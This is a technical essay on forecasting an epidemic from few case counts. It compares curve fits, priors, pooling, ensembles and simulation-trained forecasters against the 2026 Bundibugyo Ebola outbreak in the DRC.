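The exponential fitted to all five totals has a growth rate of 0.193 per day, and its forecast for report 40 is 24 times too high. At that rate cases double every 3.6 days, so a 20-day forecast covers more than five doublings, well past the sensible limit of two or three. This fit uses report numbers as days, as Mwenebitu and colleagues do. Using calendar dates adds a day between the first two rows and lowers the forecast to about 23,000.

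The forecaster could have seen the problem on 3 June. The fitted exponential gives 558 cases at report 20, when the reported total was 381. The curve lies above the first and last totals and below the three in between, which means growth was slowing. Its 95 per cent prediction interval for report 40 runs from about 600 cases to 1.2 million, which contains the reported total but is far too wide to use for planning.

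Adding a squared term to capture the slowdown would have given a worse forecast. A quadratic fitted to the same five logarithms has an AIC 5.7 points lower than the exponential's, which many forecasters would take as good evidence for the quadratic. But it peaks just after report 20 and then falls, giving a running total of about 8 cases at report 40. AICc is undefined for the quadratic with five points, so a forecaster using AICc would have kept the exponential and forecast 26,000 cases.

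At report 40, the straight line was 24 per cent too low and the exponential based on the latest interval was 50 per cent too high. Ten days ahead, that exponential was within about 2 per cent, partly because it started from the actual total, while the fitted exponential started 46 per cent above it.

Akem and Oben published a similar five-point fit, using counts up to 27 May. They estimated growth of 22.8 per cent a day and a doubling time of 3.4 days. At that rate, the 125 cases on 27 May would have grown to about 530 a week later, compared with the 381 reported on 3 June. They did not use the fit as a forecast, and they warned that it described confirmed counts, which depended heavily on testing.

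### How a testing backlog inflates early growth

The growth rate of confirmed cases is the growth rate of infections plus that of ascertainment, the share of infections that laboratories confirm. If infections double every ten days while ascertainment rises from 10 to 40 per cent over 20 days, confirmed cases grow sixteenfold in that time, which is equivalent to doubling every five days.

The confirmed share was probably rising quickly in late May. On 27 May laboratories had 126 samples waiting, and the laboratory in Ituri, the province at the centre of the epidemic, analysed only 3 of the 73 samples it received that day, according to Akem and Oben. The confirmed total more than doubled in two days, from 125 on 27 May to 263 on 29 May.

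The 126 waiting samples could not have produced all 138 new confirmations, even if every one had been positive, so laboratories must also have tested samples collected later. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, report that testing was expanding rapidly at the time and included people whom health workers had earlier listed as suspected cases. Many of the people confirmed in those two days had therefore probably fallen ill well before then.

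Confirmed cases rose 48-fold between 14 May and 3 June. McCabe and colleagues assumed, based loosely on early genetic data, that infections were doubling every 7 to 14 days, which would mean about a 3-fold to 7-fold rise over those 20 days. To account for the rest of the growth in confirmed cases, the share of infections that laboratories confirmed would have had to rise about 7-fold to 18-fold.

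Such an increase is plausible, because laboratories had confirmed only a small part of the outbreak when the increase began. McCabe and colleagues estimated that the DRC had roughly 280 to 2,520 cases by 27 May, compared with the 125 confirmed. They used two methods, one based on deaths and the other on infected travellers to Uganda.

A backlog can mislead in the opposite direction once laboratories catch up. The confirmed share then rises more slowly, so growth in confirmed cases slows even if the virus spreads as quickly as before. The growth rate of the confirmed total fell from 0.184 per day between reports 10 and 15 to 0.035 between reports 30 and 35. Some of that fall probably happened because laboratories had caught up. Fitting a saturating curve to the whole series means interpreting all of it as a sign that the epidemic is approaching its final size.

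### Four curves fitted to 21 totals

Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted four curves by least squares to 21 running totals from 14 May to 14 July. They could obtain 53 of the 61 reports and chose 21 without setting a selection rule beforehand. The table gives each curve's root mean squared error (RMSE) beside its scores.

| Curve | Main parameters | RMSE (cases) | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r = 0.0391 per day | 128.0 | 270.8 | 272.5 |
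| Logistic | K = 2,435, r = 0.078 per day | 55.9 | 239.1 | 240.8 |
| Gompertz | K = 3,512, growth rate decaying at 0.034 per day | 34.1 | 218.4 | 220.1 |
| Richards | K = 3,486, shape parameter 0.01 | 34.4 | 222.2 | 223.4 |

With 21 data points, both scores are defined for every curve, and they give the same ranking. The Gompertz curve scores better than the logistic by 21 AICc units and better than the exponential by 52. But the errors in running totals are correlated, so these gaps overstate the evidence for the Gompertz curve. The ranking also reflects only how well each curve fits past data, as Mwenebitu and colleagues stress.

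In the Richards fit, the data did little to constrain the epidemic's final size, K. Mwenebitu and colleagues did not allow the shape parameter to fall below 0.01, and the best fit lay exactly on that limit, where the Richards curve is almost identical to the Gompertz. This fit gave a K of about 3,500. When they removed the limit and refitted the same 21 totals, the shape parameter became −0.66, the RMSE fell to 18.9 cases and K rose above 24,000.

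Applying the paper's AICc formula to the RMSE of the unrestricted fit gives about 197, 21 points better than the Gompertz, so the scores would not have favoured the smaller figure. Mwenebitu and colleagues set the limit to exclude solutions they considered biologically implausible. They concluded that the final size could not be identified from data up to 14 July and that no K in the table should be taken as an estimate of it.

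### New cases were still rising

In the fitted Gompertz curve, new cases peak at 44 a day at report 43, in late June, and fall to 38 a day by 14 July. In the fitted logistic curve, they peak at 47 a day at report 42 and then fall to 28 a day.

Reported new cases rose instead, averaging 30 a day between reports 30 and 35, 39 a day between reports 40 and 44, and about 50 a day over the last 11 reports. A forecaster who plotted new cases on 14 July, rather than the running total, would have seen no peak.

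The unrestricted Richards curve was more accurate on this point. With a shape parameter of −0.66, new cases peak when the total reaches about a fifth of K (here, at least 4,700 cases), so the curve showed new cases still rising in mid-July. Its implied peak was somewhat late, since new cases peaked in late July, according to Infection Control Today (2026), when the total was still below 4,400.

### Four checks on the Gompertz curve

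Mwenebitu and colleagues tested how well the Gompertz curve would have forecast the total of 2,073 on 14 July by fitting it separately to the data up to reports 39, 44, 50 and 55. The forecasts were too low by 27.0, 21.9, 12.2 and 5.6 per cent respectively.

The paper's series of 13 totals also allows a comparison with two simpler forecasts, both calculated retrospectively. In the table, the straight line continues the average daily increase over the latest interval between totals, and the exponential continues the growth rate over that interval. Report 39 is not among the 13 totals, so in the first row both forecasts start from report 40, with one more day of data than the Gompertz curve had.

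| Last report used | Gompertz | Straight line | Exponential, latest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (Gompertz) or 40 | 1,514 (−27%) | 1,895 (−9%) | 2,390 (+15%) |
| 44 | 1,620 (−22%) | 1,937 (−7%) | 2,220 (+7%) |
| 50 | 1,820 (−12%) | 1,994 (−4%) | 2,132 (+3%) |
| 55 | 1,956 (−6%) | 2,109 (+2%) | 2,170 (+5%) |

The straight line and the exponential both forecast cases more accurately than the Gompertz curve every time, even six days ahead, although the Gompertz had fitted the past data best. Part of its error came from its starting level, because a least-squares curve need not pass through the latest total. Fitted to all 21 points, the Gompertz gives 2,024 cases on 14 July, 49 too few, and the logistic gives 1,992.

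All four forecasts are for the same date and share most of their data, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would, as Mwenebitu and colleagues acknowledge. Mwenebitu and colleagues also left out earlier starting dates because the early counts constrained K so poorly.

### The July projections and what followed

Mwenebitu and colleagues projected the running total of cases six months ahead, to 14 January 2027. The logistic curve gives 2,435 cases, with a 95 per cent range of 2,182 to 2,722. The Gompertz curve gives 3,508, with a range of 3,049 to 4,110. Their third projection continues the average increase of the previous fortnight, 47.6 cases a day, and reaches 10,839. They describe all three as planning scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not forecasts of the final size.

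By 9 August, less than four weeks after the projections began, the epidemic had passed the top of both ranges, with a total of 4,381 according to *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*. By 14 November, Global.health had counted 11,407 cases in the DRC and four other countries, already more than the highest projection, whose target date was still two months away. The paper with the projections appeared on 6 October, when WHO's total was 8,728, more than twice the Gompertz curve's final size. Its data ended on 14 July, and the authors left the comparison with later counts to future work.

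The next table makes that comparison. The rows for the logistic, the Gompertz and the exponential fitted to the whole series use Mwenebitu and colleagues' parameters, and the straight line uses their 47.6 cases a day. The remaining row is an exponential that starts from 2,073 cases and grows at 0.0277 per day, the running total's growth rate over the last fortnight. All the figures for later dates were calculated with hindsight. The reported totals come from WHO's bulletins, except the count for 9 August.

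| Forecast from 14 July | 9 August | 26 August | 7 September | 6 October | 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2,366 | 2,416 | 2,427 | 2,434 | 2,435 |
| Gompertz | 2,798 | 3,092 | 3,227 | 3,403 | 3,496 |
| Straight line | 3,312 | 4,122 | 4,693 | 6,075 | 8,791 |
| Exponential, last fortnight | 4,263 | 6,830 | 9,530 | 21,300 | 103,000 |
| Exponential, whole series | 6,290 | 12,200 | 19,500 | 60,700 | 564,000 |
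| Reported | 4,381 | 5,794 | 6,757 | 8,728 | 12,550 |

Up to six weeks ahead, the exponential curve using the last fortnight's growth rate was the closest. It was 3 per cent too low on 9 August and 18 per cent too high on 26 August, when the straight line was 29 per cent too low. By 7 September the two were about equally wrong, with the exponential too high by a factor of 1.41 and the line too low by a factor of 1.44. By 2 December the exponential was eight times the reported total, while the straight line was 30 per cent too low.

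These results fit the limit of two or three doublings. At a growth rate of 0.0277 per day, the total doubles every 25 days, so the forecast for 26 August covered 1.7 doublings and the forecast for 7 September covered 2.2. The forecast for 6 October covered 3.4 doublings and was 2.4 times too high.

The exponential fitted to the whole series was far worse than the local one, although its growth rate, 0.0391 per day, was only 0.0114 higher. It averaged the fast growth of May with the slower growth of July, and on 14 July it was already about 200 cases above the reported total. The saturating curves were too low from the beginning. On 2 December the Gompertz forecast was 28 per cent of the reported total and the logistic forecast was 19 per cent.

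The exponential forecast well for some weeks and then failed because daily new cases rose for a few weeks after the forecasts began, fell, and then stayed roughly steady. WHO's total rose by an average of 89 cases a day between 14 July and 9 August, nearly twice the rate of early July. The average then fell to 83 a day until 26 August, 80 until 7 September and 71 until 23 September. From 6 October to 2 December it was 67 a day.

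### New cases, damping and a line drawn in October

A forecaster on 14 July could also have worked from new cases instead of the running total. There were 492 new cases between reports 30 and 44 and 667 between reports 47 and 61, a growth rate of about 0.125 per week, or a doubling every five and a half weeks. The forecasts in the table start from the last fortnight's average of 333 new cases a week and use the damped trend, with φ ranging from 0 (the straight line) to 1 (exponential growth in new cases). These calculations are also retrospective.

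| Share of growth kept each week, φ | 26 August | 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,122 | 8,791 |
| 0.8 | 4,700 | 12,200 |
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 15,800 |
| 1 | 5,400 | 34,600 |
| Reported | 5,794 | 12,550 |

The exponential did better at both dates when it was based on new cases instead of the running total. It was 7 per cent too low on 26 August, and on 2 December it was 2.8 times too high rather than eight times. It improved because new cases were growing at only about two-thirds of the rate of the running total, which had started from almost nothing in May.

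The damped trend with φ = 0.8 was only 3 per cent off in total cases after 20 weeks, but this was partly luck. It forecast a gradual rise to about 78 new cases a day, while the real number jumped to about 89 and then fell to 67. The forecast total was 18 per cent too low on 26 August, but later overestimates made up most of the difference. The counts up to 14 July gave no reason to choose 0.8 over 0.9, and 0.9 produces a December total 30 per cent higher.

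By October the straight line was the obvious forecast, because weekly new cases had barely changed for three weeks. Adding the latest figure of 487 cases a week to the 6 October total gives about 12,690 cases by 2 December, 1 per cent above the reported count. Continuing the total's latest percentage growth rate instead gives about 13,590, which is 8 per cent too high. A straight-line forecast from July had been 30 per cent too low.

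That success was measured on confirmed cases, and limited testing can also keep those counts level. WHO's October bulletin said the national figure combined areas where the epidemic was clearly slowing with areas where it was still growing.

### CDC's scenarios for late August

In June CDC instead used a branching process, which simulates chains of infection that each start from one person. CDC kept the first 500 simulations that reached an assumed number of deaths by 24 May and had a first death by 24 April. It did not know the true number of deaths, so it repeated this for assumed totals of 50, 100 and 200.

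Each simulation assumed that, from 24 May, a fixed share of people with symptoms were isolated after an average delay of two days and then infected nobody. CDC compared shares of 20, 50, 70 and 95 per cent and recorded the size of each simulated outbreak as of 22 August. The resulting probabilities depend on the share isolated, and CDC did not say which share was most likely.

Among simulations that assumed 50 deaths by 24 May and 20 per cent isolation, 85 per cent had at least 10,000 cases by 22 August and 65 per cent had at least 20,000. At 50 per cent isolation, 17 per cent reached 20,000, and at 70 per cent isolation, 6 per cent reached 10,000. The assumed starting size mattered nearly as much. Assuming 200 deaths instead of 50 raised the share of simulations reaching 10,000 cases at 70 per cent isolation from 6 to 42 per cent.

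Interpolating between the counts of 9 and 26 August gives about 5,460 confirmed cases on 22 August. CDC's model includes all infections, while the official figures include only confirmed ones. In late August an official of Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, said experts believed only 30 to 40 per cent of cases were being detected, according to Health Policy Watch. That would mean about 14,000 to 18,000 infections, although the confirmed count alone, at well below 10,000, looks like the result of good isolation.

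With 50 assumed deaths, 20 per cent of the simulations with 20 per cent isolation had a total of between 10,000 and 20,000 cases, compared with about 5 per cent of those with 70 per cent isolation. On this measure, the epidemic looks more like CDC's poor-isolation scenario, though smaller than most of that scenario's simulations.

Deaths support the same reading without any correction for missed cases. The DRC had about 2,600 confirmed deaths by 22 August, again by interpolation. With 70 per cent isolation and 50 deaths by 24 May, only 10 per cent of simulations reached 2,000 deaths. With 100 deaths by 24 May, 27 per cent did, so a larger outbreak at the start is another possible explanation. Health Policy Watch reported that 97 per cent of the previous week's deaths had occurred outside Ebola treatment centres, which also suggests weak isolation.

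The detection estimate is uncertain. Dividing 2,600 deaths by the 33 per cent fatality that McCabe and colleagues took from earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks gives about 7,900 cases. This figure is too low if health workers missed some deaths, and it leaves out recent patients who had yet to die. In June, one modelling group estimated that infections were 3.0 to 10.2 times the reported cases. The same multiples would give about 16,000 to 56,000 infections in August, and the higher figure would place the outbreak in a different category of CDC's results.

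ECDC said in June that the scenarios were probably too high. CDC's median R0 was 2.51, compared with an estimate of 1.37 for the 2012 outbreak of the same virus. The model also left out people's own precautions, and ECDC thought the method could overestimate cases at longer horizons. If isolation was poor, an outbreak of 14,000 to 18,000 infections is consistent with that criticism. But nobody measured the share of patients isolated by CDC's definition, so the outcome cannot show whether the transmission assumptions or the isolation scenario was wrong.

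### What a single epidemic can establish

The five dates in the July comparison all come from one epidemic, and a forecast that is too low in August is likely to be too low in September as well. The comparison is therefore much closer to one test than to five. If new cases had peaked in mid-July, as many earlier outbreaks did after a few generations of infection, the Gompertz curve would have looked good and the exponential would have failed within weeks.

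The ranking also depends on choices a forecaster makes before seeing the outcome, such as how many days of data to use for the growth rate. The exponential gave 6,830 cases for 26 August using the last fortnight's rate, about 7,300 using the last three weeks, and about 5,900, almost exactly right, using only the last six days. Someone comparing curves afterwards could therefore choose a window that makes the exponential look excellent.

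Conditions also changed after July. Health authorities sent frontline health workers vaccine doses designed for another Ebola virus, and fighting and displacement disrupted the response. The number of health zones with confirmed cases rose from 45 in mid-July to 69 by December. A curve fitted to the national total cannot predict an outbreak in a health zone that has not yet reported a case. Mwenebitu and colleagues could not fit curves to individual zones because the reports did not include a separate series for each one.

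## What can be used besides one curve and a few case counts?

A forecaster with only five case counts must wait for more, but usually has other information. Epidemiologists often know roughly how many people each case of a disease infects and how quickly, how earlier outbreaks went, and when a government imposed a lockdown. This knowledge can partly make up for the missing data, but it can mislead when it comes from another time or place. A forecaster who still cannot choose a curve can combine several.

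### A prior for the growth rate

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a range of plausible values for a parameter, set before looking at the data. For the growth rate r, a forecaster can calculate one from the disease's R and generation interval. Miyama, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Phenomenological and mechanistic models for predicting early transmission data of COVID-19*, use the formula

R = (1 + r v² T)^(1/v²)

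where T is the mean generation interval and v is its standard deviation divided by its mean, which they set at 0.5.

For Ebola, T is about 15 days, and estimates of R for the early months of the 2014 epidemic ranged from about 1.5 to 2.5. With v = 0.5, these values give an r between 0.20 and 0.48 per week. Treating this as a 95 per cent range gives a prior for r with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.07.

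Suppose the five invented counts (20, 31, 45, 72 and 104) came from an Ebola epidemic, and each count's variance is six times its mean. We combine the estimate of r from these counts with the prior estimate by weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the two precisions.

| Source of the estimate | r per week | Standard error | 95% range |
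|---|---|---|---|
| Five counts alone | 0.41 | 0.115 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| Prior alone | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Combined | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.24 to 0.48 |

The prior has 73 per cent of the weight. If the epidemic kept growing at the same pace, the forecaster would need about two more weekly counts to reach the same precision without the prior. In a forecast four weeks ahead, the prior reduces the uncertainty due to r alone from a factor of 2.5 in either direction to a factor of 1.6.

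### When the prior is wrong

If the epidemic actually grew at 0.60 per week, which would require an R of about 3, the combined estimate would average 0.41, and the forecast four weeks ahead would typically be about half the true figure. The combined 95 per cent range for the growth rate would contain the true value in only about 1 per cent of such epidemics. The range from the five counts alone would be much wider, but it would usually contain the true value.

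Comparing the prior with the data does not reliably reveal the problem. The gap between 0.34 and 0.60 is only about 1.9 times the scatter expected from noise and the prior's uncertainty, so a standard 5 per cent test would miss it about half the time.

The prior can help without being exactly right. If s is the standard error from the counts and τ is the prior's standard deviation, the combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the estimate from the counts alone whenever the prior's mean is within √(s² + 2τ²) of the truth. Here that distance is 0.15 per week. A cautious forecaster can also widen the prior. In the fast epidemic, doubling its standard deviation to 0.14 would give a typical range of 0.32 to 0.67, which contains the true value, but would raise the standard error from 0.06 to 0.09.

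A growth-rate prior derived from R describes infections, while the counts describe confirmed cases. In the 2026 Bundibugyo epidemic, a testing backlog inflated the first five totals, which grew at 1.35 per week, far above the prior's range. Averaging the prior with that estimate would have been a mistake, and the prior was more useful as a warning about the data.

The choice of past outbreak matters too. The DRC had 381 confirmed cases on 3 June and 1,118 on 23 June. A forecaster who started from 381 and used an R of 1.37, an estimate for the 2012 outbreak of the same virus, would have predicted about 590 cases for 23 June. With an R of 2.51, the median in CDC's scenarios, the forecast would have been about 1,510.

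### Fixing or sharing a parameter

Fixing a parameter at a value from elsewhere is the same as using a prior with no width. The parameter no longer adds variance, but any error in its value biases the forecast.

The deceleration parameter p is a good candidate because it is hard to estimate from a few case counts. Chowell and Viboud's average p for the West African Ebola districts was about 0.6. We can fix p at 0.6, start from the latest total on 14 July 2026, and choose r to match the growth of the last fortnight. The next table compares the resulting forecasts with the reported totals. It also shows forecasts for p = 0.1 and p = 1, roughly the lowest and highest values among the districts.

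| Forecast from 14 July | 26 August | 6 October | 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 4,270 | 6,500 | 9,600 |
| p = 0.6 | 5,170 | 9,820 | 19,500 |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 6,830 | 21,300 | 103,000 |
| Reported | 5,794 | 8,728 | 12,550 |

With p = 0.6, the forecast was within about 15 per cent for twelve weeks, better than either the straight line or the exponential. From 3 June, the same method was within 12 per cent for 20 days. But we made both calculations knowing the outcome, and a forecaster at the time would have had no strong reason to apply an average over districts to a national total. By December, the forecasts for the lowest and highest values of p differ by a factor of ten.

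Forecasters can also combine estimates from several regions of the same epidemic. Suppose ten districts each report five weekly counts, each district's own estimate of r has a standard error of 0.115, and the true rates vary between districts with a standard deviation of 0.10. Using the average of all ten for every district gives a typical error of about 0.10. Moving each district's estimate 57 per cent of the way towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling, reduces the error to about 0.08. Partial pooling helps less when the districts differ more, and a testing backlog that affects all of them also biases the average.

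More elaborate ways of sharing information have a mixed record. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026) compared 11 forecasting methods that use information from neighbouring regions with three that use only each region's own history. Many of the spatial methods did not forecast better with the extra information, even with added assumptions about how epidemics spread. They often underpredicted outbreaks or missed them. *Transfer Learning using 66 Diseases for Disease Forecasting Applications* (2026) shares information between diseases to make up for short or noisy histories.

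Geographic data may be more useful for predicting where cases will appear than how many there will be. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that combines case records with data on population, climate and travel. In five weekly forecasts of the 2026 Ebola epidemic, the ten health zones it ranked as highest risk included 15 of the 18 that became newly infected. A published Bayesian model identified about 73 per cent, or roughly 13 of 18. The difference of two zones could easily be chance, but either list gives a response team likely locations of new infections, which a curve for the national total cannot.

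### Five Ebola outbreaks after 100 days

Past outbreaks can also help forecasters judge how large a new one might become. *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks* compares the 2026 epidemic with the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks and the two largest Ebola outbreaks before it.

| Outbreak | Cases in about the first 100 days | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2007 (Bundibugyo) | fewer than 50 | 131 |
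| DRC, 2012 (Bundibugyo) | fewer than 50 | 62 |
| West Africa, 2014 | 759 | 28,610 |
| DRC, 2018 | 333 | 3,470 |
| DRC, 2026 (Bundibugyo) | 5,458 | 12,550 by 2 December |

On 15 May 2026, the obvious comparison was with the two earlier outbreaks of the same virus. A prior for the final size based on them would have been badly wrong, and it would already have been wrong that day, because the health ministry had identified 246 suspected cases.

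Multiplying the 100-day count by the growth ratios of past outbreaks works no better. The final size was about 38 times the 100-day count in 2014 and about 10 times in 2018. Applied to 5,458 cases, those ratios give final sizes of about 206,000 and 57,000. The comparison includes the 2014 and 2018 outbreaks because they were the largest, so their ratios are likely to be unusually high. The case definitions also differ, since the 2026 figure counts only confirmed cases and the 2014 figure includes probable and suspected ones. The 2026 outbreak also had more cases than the others when it was detected, so its first 100 days began at a later stage of spread.

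The same history was more useful for checking a fitted curve. On 14 July, day 61, the Gompertz curve implied that 59 per cent of all the epidemic's cases had occurred. In the two large outbreaks, only 3 and 10 per cent of cases came in the first 100 days or so. By mid-July the 2026 epidemic was far larger than either had been at day 100, and it was still growing. This comparison gave good reason to doubt the Gompertz estimate of the final size, although it did not show what the right one was.

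### Models that include the lockdown

Miyama and colleagues tested whether knowledge about transmission improves forecasts. They fitted four models to daily confirmed COVID-19 cases in China from 4 January 2020, stopping at 1, 5 or 9 February (before, at and after the peak). Each model then forecast the next seven days.

Two of the models, the Richards curve and a symmetrical bell-shaped curve derived from the standard susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) model, included no information about the lockdown. The other two were an exponential and an SIR model in which transmission could change on 28 January, when the lockdown covered nearly all of Hubei province. The table gives the root mean squared error in daily cases.

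| Data up to | Richards | Bell curve | Exponential with lockdown | SIR with lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 15,362 | 1,858 | 1,585 | 1,604 |
| 5 February | 1,375 | 1,244 | 457 | 934 |
| 9 February | 968 | 1,549 | 823 | 627 |

The two models that included the lockdown had the lowest errors at all three dates. All four models used the same counts, forecast horizon and Poisson fitting method, but only these two also used the date of the lockdown and the delay between infection and reporting, which averaged about ten and a half days. With that delay, the lockdown's effect on reported cases would mostly appear after about 7 February, so a curve fitted on 1 February had almost no way to detect it.

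The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing about the lockdown more clearly than that of modelling transmission. The exponential with lockdown is a simple curve with one change of growth rate and a reporting delay. It has no susceptible population or immunity, yet it beat the SIR model at two of the three dates. A fairer test would have given the Richards curve a break on 28 January too, or removed the break from the other two models.

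The ranking after the peak is also fragile. China changed its case definition in mid-February, and Miyama and colleagues tried several adjustments for the change. When they assumed that only 80 per cent of the later cases would have met the old definition, the Richards curve had a smaller error than the SIR model with lockdown (652 against 882).

Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, ran something close to the missing test. They gave a conventional transmission model and a neural network trained to obey the same equations detailed information about transmission, including the length of the infectious period, contact rates between age groups and the risk of death at each age. They deliberately left out lockdowns and changes in movement.

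A neural network and a conventional model both beat a simple baseline on data from a simulated epidemic that followed the same equations as the models. For weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave, both did worse than the baseline, with errors about 2.5 times as large as the baseline's for the neural network and 3.6 times as large for the conventional model. Behaviour changed sharply during that wave, and neither model could represent the change. For an early forecast, the date and likely effect of an intervention may be more useful than a detailed account of how the disease spreads.

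### Combining curves with equal weights

When the data cannot identify the best curve, a forecaster can average the forecasts. Averaging reduces error if the curves' errors partly cancel. Suppose one curve has an expected squared error of 1, another has 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The expected squared errors for four ways of using them are:

- 0.95 for the best possible weights, which are 82 and 18 per cent
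- 1.00 for the better curve alone
- 1.10 for equal weights
- 1.38 for whichever curve came closer to the latest count

A forecaster who knew which curve was better would use it alone or give it most of the weight. Choosing from a single test would pick the worse curve 38 per cent of the time, and equal weights would do better. Equal weights are not safe when one curve is very bad. If the second curve's squared error were 4 instead of 2, the equal-weight average would have a squared error of 1.75.

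The forecasts made from the July 2026 data show why the method of averaging matters. The five curves' totals for 2 December ranged from 2,435 to 564,000. Their mean was about 136,000, eleven times the reported total, because it included the 564,000 forecast by the exponential fitted to the whole series. The median was the straight line's forecast at all five dates, and it was 24 to 31 per cent too low.

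Before combining curves, a forecaster should also drop any that give impossible forecasts, such as the quadratic that put the running total at 8 after 381 cases had been confirmed.

### Learning the weights from the data

Combining curves widens forecast intervals, which are usually too narrow when they come from a single fit. *Fractional Order or False Memory* measured this with a fractional SIR model, which adds one parameter, the order, to the standard SIR model so that the epidemic's whole past can influence its current rate of change. The results here come from the paper's 60 simulated epidemics with Poisson noise, which peaked on day 95.

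One forecast used only the best-fitting order, and another only the standard SIR model, which has an order of 1. The ensemble combined nine orders between 0.6 and 1 and gave more weight to those that fitted better, using the same kind of formula as Akaike weights.

| Share of outcomes inside the 90% interval | 60 days of data | 80 days of data |
|---|---|---|
| Later daily counts, single fitted model | 14–16% | 15–16% |
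| Later daily counts, ensemble | 67% | 91% |
| Size of the peak, single fitted model | 2% | 2% |
| Size of the peak, ensemble | 55% | 95% |

With 80 days of data, the ensemble's intervals were about right, but with 60 days they were still too narrow. The first 60 counts gave almost no information about the order, so the best-fitting order was close to arbitrary and the largest weight averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.11 if all the weights had been equal.

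With 60 days of data, the ensemble's central forecast missed the size of the peak by 39 per cent on average, compared with 26 per cent for the standard SIR model, because the ensemble gave weight to low orders that predict very large peaks. The list of candidate models therefore acts as a prior, and a poor candidate can make the average worse. The ensemble's intervals also look better than they should in this comparison, because the single-model forecasts ignored all uncertainty in the fitted parameters, as many published forecasts do.

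Weights can also change as the epidemic develops. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* adapted multi-armed bandit methods, which move weight towards models that have recently done well but keep trying the others. The study combined ten models, including the exponential, Gompertz and Richards curves, and compared them in twelve settings from three US waves. The table gives the mean weighted interval score (lower is better).

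| Method | Mean score | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Best adaptive ensemble | 24,439 | 91% |
| Weights based on past scores | 24,915 | 76% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 25,152 | 53% |
| Equal weights | 25,381 | 76% |
| No change | 26,450 | 74% |

The best adaptive ensemble scored about 4 per cent better on average than the equal-weight ensemble, but it did better in only six of the twelve settings. Its main advantage was in coverage, and its intervals were nearly twice as wide.

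The settings with only ten days of data are the closest to an early epidemic. Simple exponential smoothing had the best score in five of those six settings, and ARIMA, a standard time-series method, was best in the other. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts a flat line at a weighted average of recent counts, so it is similar to a no-change forecast. The adaptive ensembles, which were not best in any of the six, weighted each model by how well it fitted the calibration window, because ten days were too few to set any aside for test forecasts. This favored models that fitted closely, but a close fit is a poor guide to forecasts when data are scarce.

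These were established waves of a national epidemic, and the ten-day windows included peaks and declines. Flat forecasts would perform worse in a new outbreak that is still growing fast.

### Forecasters trained on simulated epidemics

A neural network needs far more data than a new outbreak can provide, but it can learn from simulated outbreaks. In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster on more than 400 million simulated days of epidemics and no real data. The simulations included diseases that spread between people, through insects and through the environment, with waves, seasons, interventions and imperfect reporting. The model takes past counts and forecasts the next weeks without refitting. In effect, the simulations serve as a prior for the whole curve instead of for one parameter.

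The next table gives the average error relative to a no-change forecast, so a figure below 1 is better than no change. Exponential smoothing was refitted at every forecast date.

| Series | Mantis | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue cases, Brazil | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Scarlet fever cases, US | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Smallpox cases, US | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Hepatitis B cases, US | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Mantis, a network trained on simulated epidemics, had a relative error of 0.65 in forecasting COVID-19 deaths in US states early in the pandemic. The CDC's ensemble of expert forecasts had a relative error of 0.66 and a slightly better weighted interval score. The same network trained only on real COVID-19 data, updated as the pandemic went on, had 3.6 times Mantis's error, so learning from simulations worked much better than learning from one short epidemic.

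This is the strongest evidence that prior knowledge of many epidemics can replace a long history of one, but it is weaker evidence about forecasting from only the first five to twenty counts. Dengue, smallpox, scarlet fever and hepatitis B all had years of records, and the main results do not separate forecasts by the length of the history. Mantis also used hospital admissions in its COVID-19 forecasts, and its errors were larger without them. Its developers built the simulator after the pandemic and designed it to include epidemics like COVID-19, so the test was less blind than a forecast made in March 2020.

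Mantis also inherits the simulator's assumptions. In one Brazilian state it forecast a dengue surge 18 weeks earlier than it happened, although it got the height of the peak about right.

Mantis's training data are now public. Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, released 500,000 simulated outbreaks, each with both true infections and reported cases. They state that public health agencies in several countries use Mantis. The simulator discards outbreaks that die out at once. This suits forecasts of outbreaks people have already noticed, but it would bias an estimate of whether the first few cases will spread. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) trains another forecaster similarly, on millions of simulated epidemics.

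*IDOBE*, a collection of more than 10,000 outbreaks of 13 diseases, provides a closer test for new outbreaks (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026). Among the 11 baseline methods compared, a simple type of neural network was the most reliable overall, but statistical methods did best before the peak, when early forecasts are made.

### Presenting a forecast when the curve is undecided

If several curves remain plausible, the forecaster can publish all of them and name each one for its assumption. A hospital manager learns more from "new cases stay at the present level" than from "linear model". The forecasts should cover a short period and give a date when new case counts will show which assumption has failed.

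For example, on 14 July 2026 a forecaster could have published this table for the DRC:

| If... | Curve | New cases in one week | New cases in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| the epidemic is close to its end | Logistic | 165 | 274 |
| growth keeps slowing and new cases fall | Gompertz | 251 | 470 |
| new cases stay at the latest fortnight's level | Straight line | 333 | 667 |
| the total keeps growing at its latest rate | Exponential | 444 | 982 |

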